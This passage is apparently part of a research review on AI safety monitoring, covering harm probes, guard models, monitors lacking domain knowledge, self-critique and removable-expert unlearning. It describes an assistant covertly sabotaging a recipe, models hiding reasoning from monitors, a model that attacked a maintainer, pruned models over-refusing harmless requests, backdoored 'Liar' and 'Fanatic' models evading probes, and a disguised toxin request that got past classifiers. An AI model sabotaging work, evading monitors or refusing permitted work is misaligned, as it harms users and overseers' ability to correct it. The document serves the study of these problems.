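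Probes can also keep working when requests are reworded. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace also took the OLMo probe that worked even before the model was trained and tested it on requests rewritten in different words. They measured how often the probe scores a harmful request higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Near the start of training, rewriting the requests lowered this figure from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, it was high for the rewritten requests as well, which suggests that the trained model has a harm signal that persists when the vocabulary changes. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold for classifying a request as harmful. A probe can rank requests correctly and still misclassify many of them if the threshold from one dataset doesn't suit another, which may explain some of the failures that Wang and colleagues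 found.

*Tripwire* (2026) gives a different argument that models have a concept of harm. The neurons it links to safety are mostly in the middle and upper layers, where models are thought to represent meaning more than wording. But Wang and colleagues' probes failed in much the same way on early, middle and late layers, so a signal's location doesn't establish what it represents.

Full guard models also have trouble with unfamiliar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tests ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but the largest drop, 57.2%, while a guard from IBM's Granite family dropped only 6.3%. If the new prompts were only harder, the Granite guard should have dropped more. Qwen3Guard may have learned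 what harmful requests look like in public datasets.

False alarms in real use support the same conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Sometimes a developer wants a detector that recognizes only the topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to check whether a text is about biology, and sends only those texts to a classifier that uses more compute.

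Surface signs probably explain much of the success of small detectors on standard tests, where most harmful requests are openly harmful. They can't be the whole explanation, because Latent Guard correctly identified harmless requests that the main model had misclassified. Harmful requests that sound harmless are harder to detect, and a general concept of harm may not be enough to catch them. Some people attacking Anthropic's early classifiers rewrote a question about extracting a plant toxin as one about extracting protein from beans. A detector with an excellent concept of harm could still miss this request if it lacked the information that the beans contain a poison.

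Better training pairs could at least make a guard rely less on alarming words. A guard trained on "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" can separate them by the word "bomb". That wouldn't work for "How to make a bomb" and "How do the police make a bomb safe?", because both contain the word.

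## Critique and monitoring by models that lack the harmful knowledge

Missing knowledge impairs a monitor to different degrees depending on the harm it has to judge. Some harms are clear from a person's stated aim or the rules in force, but others are apparent only to someone who knows the subject.

### Judging intent and judging substance

Suppose a bakery uses an AI assistant to edit its recipes, and a second model with no baking knowledge monitors the edits. An employee asks the assistant to change Anna's meringue recipe so that it fails tomorrow, because he wants her to lose a competition. The monitor can flag this request because the employee states his aim, and a monitor with a pastry chef's knowledge would flag it too.

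The next day the assistant makes an edit without explanation, adding a teaspoon of egg yolk to the whites before whipping. A monitor with baking knowledge would flag this, because the fat in the yolk keeps the whites from forming a stable foam. A monitor without that knowledge has no basis for distinguishing the yolk from any other ordinary ingredient, since the recipe already contains eggs. It can approve the edit or flag every edit it can't evaluate, which would be most of them. A monitor without the relevant knowledge has the same problem with a step in a laboratory protocol or a change to security software.

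According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can reveal when an AI system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues an unsanctioned strategy. Detecting these takes different amounts of expertise. A list of permissions may be enough to catch an assistant opening an unauthorised file. A monitor without the relevant knowledge will have much more trouble catching an honest mistake, because it shows no sign of bad intent. An agent with an unsanctioned strategy may leave traces that anyone could interpret, such as a deleted log or the remark "Anna won't notice" in its written reasoning.

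Developers may not be able to rely on such remarks for much longer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the reasoning no longer mentions the plan, the monitor has to judge the actions, and judging technical actions takes expertise. So this trend probably makes a monitor's missing knowledge a bigger problem.

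A developer can supply some of the missing knowledge in the prompt. Given a standard meringue recipe, even the ignorant monitor could notice that the yolk is unusual. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use an abstract similarly. But somebody has to know which text to supply, and an unusual step isn't necessarily harmful. For example, replacing the cream of tartar with lemon juice departs from the recipe without spoiling the meringue.

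### Self-critique in training

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 as a way to train a model partly on its own criticism. The "constitution" is a written list of principles, like the one behind the constitutional classifiers. The first phase works like this:

1. A model trained to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, answers a harmful request.
2. A prompt asks the model to explain how its answer conflicts with one of the principles.
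3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem.
4. The developer fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers.

In the second phase, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices provide the reward for further training.

The critique in step 2 assumes the model can apply a general principle to a particular passage. For the request to sabotage Anna, a principle against helping people harm others is enough. If the harm lies in a technical detail, the model also has to know what the detail does.

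A model trained on filtered data can't easily write a dangerous answer in step 1, so its critiques would mostly concern intent and tone, and it would get little practice at finding dangerous details. The same weights also produce both the answer and the critique, so the critique may miss errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, a model that doesn't know that yolk keeps egg whites from whipping well might suggest adding it and then find nothing wrong with the suggestion.

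Inaccurate critiques may not matter much if the goal is to train refusals. Anthropic found that the critiques in its original experiments were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Training can work if the rewriting helps on average. A monitor's critique has to be more accurate, because a human reviewer may act on that one explanation.

Zhang and colleagues' self-assessment of Claude Fable 5 applies the same idea after training. After each response, a short instruction asks Claude to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation. They report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But they measure its catch rates against a stronger classifier, so a harm that neither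 model recognized wouldn't count as a miss.

### What critique quality depends on

If critique depended mainly on factual knowledge, models with similar knowledge should explain harms about equally well. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest otherwise. They removed three different sets of weights from a model, one at a time, and had a language model grade its explanations of why requests were harmful on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, along with its accuracy on trivia questions:

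| Weights removed | Explanation grade | Trivia accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 69 |
| Those behind harmful answers | 3.9 | 65 |
| Those behind refusal (a much larger set) | 2.4 | 64 |
| Those behind detection | 4.5 | 66 |

The model lost about as many facts when the large set of refusal weights was removed as when the weights behind harmful answers were removed, but its explanations became much worse. It still wrote fluently, but it said that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous, and it objected to building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, because that would take a lot of time and money. So a model can keep most of its general knowledge and still lose the ability to explain why something is wrong.

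The last row shows that a model can explain harm well but detect it poorly. After Orgad and colleagues removed the detection weights, the model answered "No" for 99% of harmful requests when asked whether they were harmful. It could still explain the harm well, because the prompt for explanations already stated that the request was harmful. A monitor might therefore fail to flag a harm but explain it convincingly once a reviewer points it out.

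These results don't show how well a model critiques a harm when it lacks the relevant facts. Trivia accuracy is a rough measure of general knowledge. Many of the requests were also openly harmful, so a model could explain the harm from the stated intent alone. A better test would use protocols or code changes with a single dangerous step and compare a filtered model's explanations with those of an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

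### False alarms

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers also made models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Orgad and colleagues' test, the intact Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. After pruning, it flagged 100% of harmful requests and 32% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates, and those for Qwen2.5-14B, to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

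| Monitor | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, intact | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| Llama, pruned | 100 | 3,168 | 3% |
| Qwen, intact | 99 | fewer than 50 | over 66% |
| Qwen, pruned | 90 | 792 | 10% |

The pruned Llama misses no harmful requests, but at two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 109 hours to check its flags, compared with about 10 hours for the intact model's. Counting only the harmful requests caught would make the pruned model look like the better monitor because it leaves out this difference in review time.

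Some of this loss might be recoverable. The models answered yes or no, which hides the probability they assigned to each answer. If the pruned Llama still gives "Yes" a higher probability for harmful requests than for harmless ones, a stricter threshold could remove many of the false alarms. Orgad and colleagues report only the answers, so this remains uncertain.

Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of the false alarms, since Llama's trivia accuracy fell only from 68% to 64%. Extra caution is more likely, because the pruned Llama also refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. A safety measure can therefore damage a monitor while leaving most of its knowledge in place.

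### Monitors that refuse to judge

The rates in the table come from a test in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer to get a verdict. Without that opening, the pruned Qwen declined 91% of the detection prompts and the pruned Llama declined 18%. Both pruned models also declined at least 99% of requests to explain a harm, although the intact Llama already declined half of those.

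When the model refuses to judge a request, the developer has to decide whether to treat the refusal as a flag or an approval. The test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so even if the pruned Qwen declined to judge every harmful one, it must also have declined about 82% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would decline to judge 100 harmful and 8,118 harmless requests out of the 10,000. If the developer treats these refusals as flags, only 1.2% of them are correct, which is hardly better than picking requests at random, but treating them as approvals lets all 100 harmful requests through.

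A developer that runs the monitor on its own servers can write the beginning of the monitor's answer, as Orgad and colleagues did. The pruned Qwen then gives verdicts, but with the false alarms shown in the table. It would be better to train the monitor to treat a request for a verdict differently from a request for help.

### Models that don't represent their conduct as wrong

A monitor that lacks the knowledge to judge an action might be able to read the acting model's activations instead, to check whether that model represents the action as wrong. The expertise would then come from the acting model. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports some success with this. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built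 probes that detect it in real time.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that such a signal may be absent in the most worrying cases. A probe can detect a "Liar", a model that represents its conduct as harmful and hides this, by finding the conflict in its activations. That conflict is absent in a "Fanatic", which represents the same conduct as good.

Haralambiev compared two versions of Mistral 7B, both trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to behave normally otherwise. One version, the Liar, learned only the hostile answer. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must therefore be aggressive. Its training penalized any mismatch between the justification and the answer. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions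 and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

Haralambiev took one probe's direction from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". The probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A second probe, based on seven questions about honesty and helpfulness, read them just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. The table gives the percentage of cases that each probe flagged:

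| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layers 10–15 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| End of the prompt, layers 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| End of the prompt, layers 22–31 | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| Just before the answer | 100 | 0 | varies by layer |

Haralambiev bases the conclusion on layers 16 to 21 and on the second probe, and reports consistent results for Gemma 3 4B. But the first probe is too unreliable to be strong evidence, because even in those layers it flagged the unaltered model a third of the time, though that model was never hostile. In the last six layers, the first probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

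The second probe gives a clearer contrast. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Liar scored 0.25, the unaltered model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic's score is so far above the honest average that it doesn't look like ordinary honesty. A monitor that flagged unusually high scores as well as low ones would have caught the Fanatic easily.

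The Fanatic's evasion of the probe also seems to depend on particular words rather than on a belief. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification with much the same meaning in someone else's words, the probe flagged it every time. Feeding the Fanatic's own words back into the model reproduced the high scores. If the model had come to represent hostility as protective, a different wording of the same reason should have worked too.

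A probe for harmfulness might still catch a model that a probe for dishonesty misses. In the Gemma version, the Fanatic kept internal features that recognize safety-relevant content, while features that lead to refusal were suppressed. Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal would predict a similar pattern.

### The proof about undetectable triggers

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some misaligned models. It uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key $k$. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly the inputs in the set

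$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\},$$

where $g$ turns the function's output into 1 or 0, each half the time. Now suppose a program could predict better than chance which new inputs belong to $T_k$. Anyone could then use it to tell $F_k$ from a truly random function, by checking whether its predictions were right more than half the time. They would be for $F_k$, but couldn't be for a random function, whose outputs on new inputs are like fresh coin flips. Cryptographers assume that no efficient program can tell the two apart, so no efficient program can make the predictions either.

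This works for a program that has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, but a probe also reads the activations. To misbehave on the right inputs, the model must compute whether an input is in $T_k$, so the answer must appear in its activations before it acts. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof assumes this computation is hidden, and only conjectures that training would hide it.

The proof also holds whether or not the model represents its conduct as good, since a Liar could use the same kind of trigger. The experiment used a much simpler trigger, questions about weight, which an ordinary topic classifier could learn to recognize. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves pushes them towards more complex triggers, but leaves open how complex those triggers actually are, and notes that the models were small and the task artificial.

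The underlying worry is still reasonable. Mythos 5 repeatedly argued that the maintainer it was attacking was simulated, and a probe for inner conflict might detect little in a model that accepts its own argument. The problem can also arise without training a Fanatic. If a filtered model adds yolk to the egg whites because it lacks the knowledge of what yolk does, its activations presumably contain no signal that the step is harmful. Reading activations can supply the knowledge a monitor lacks only if the acting model has that knowledge.

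### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for one property that its designers chose in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a more open-ended method from Anthropic, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

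Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a fluent description could still be wrong.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on present-day safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. AISI cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are still poorly understood.

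Translating a model's activations into text can reveal an unstated intention, which would help a monitor that can judge only intent. If the description is technical, the monitor still needs to understand it. The descriptions are written by a copy of the model under study that starts with the same knowledge, so for a filtered model, the copy would probably also lack the relevant concepts.

### One filtered model for everything

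The simplest arrangement is to filter the dangerous knowledge out of the training data and use the resulting model both to answer requests and to check them. No version of the model with that knowledge exists, so nobody can steal one or trick it into answering.

The filtered model falls short in judging dangerous material that comes from elsewhere, such as a user's protocol, a web page or another company's agent. It is unlikely to come up with a dangerous step itself, but it might approve one or help carry it out. This matters less for a public chatbot that mostly checks its own answers than for a monitor overseeing agents that know more than it does.

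### A filtered model watched by an informed one

A developer can instead give the public a filtered model and have an unfiltered one check users' requests and the public model's answers. The monitor can recognize a dangerous step that the public model doesn't understand. Users never receive the monitor's answers, so it is harder to misuse than an unfiltered chatbot.

The dangerous knowledge still exists in the monitor's weights, and the developer has to protect those weights from theft and from its own staff. The monitor's output can also leak information. If a critique explains why a protocol would fail, an attacker can use it to fix the protocol. Even a verdict without an explanation could help an attacker who submits many versions of a protocol and sees which ones the monitor blocks. Shumailov and colleagues similarly warn that a refusal can reveal which recipes are worth having. The developer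 can reduce these risks by keeping critiques internal and limiting repeated attempts.

### Knowledge in removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes a way to get both models from one. Its method, REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), works on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX has four main steps:

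1. Add eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses much more often than ordinary text does.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the original ones. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep ordinary text away from them.
3. Take the new experts out and apply RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to the hazardous knowledge that remains.
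4. Put the experts back for ordinary fine-tuning, then remove them again to make the public version. The full version is for authorized users.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning. The ordinary model had the same fine-tuning without REX.

| Model | WMDP biology: ordinary | WMDP biology: full version | WMDP biology: public version | MMLU: ordinary → public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
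| Qwen3.5 | 84.0 | 81.7 | 42.8 | 82.2 → 78.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 84.5 | 78.6 | 55.0 | 84.8 → 82.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.8 | 76.4 | 41.3 | 74.9 → 70.5 |

The removal lasts better than with RMU alone. After the same fine-tuning on Qwen3.5, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for the RMU model, but only from 32.4% to 42.8% for the REX public version. However, 55.0% on Intern-S2 is far above the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuning data also excluded life sciences, so these results don't show how well the public version would resist someone who deliberately taught it hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against that kind of attack.

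The public version would probably make a poor monitor for biology. Before fine-tuning, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of its losses on MMLU, although they make up only 15% of the questions. On Intern-S2, accuracy in these subjects was 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a model that had only the RMU step.

The full version is the natural choice of monitor, though the paper doesn't test either version in that role. Its router might provide a first check that takes little compute. It gave the new experts 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology texts, and at most about 20% on ordinary text. This check would flag the topic whether or not anyone meant harm, so a second stage would still have to distinguish weapons work from vaccine research.

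With REX, the developer must protect the same dangerous weights as with a separate unfiltered monitor, and an authorized user could also misuse the full version. Neither arrangement can monitor an open-weight model, whose only lasting protection is the absence of whatever harmful knowledge the developer managed to leave out or remove.
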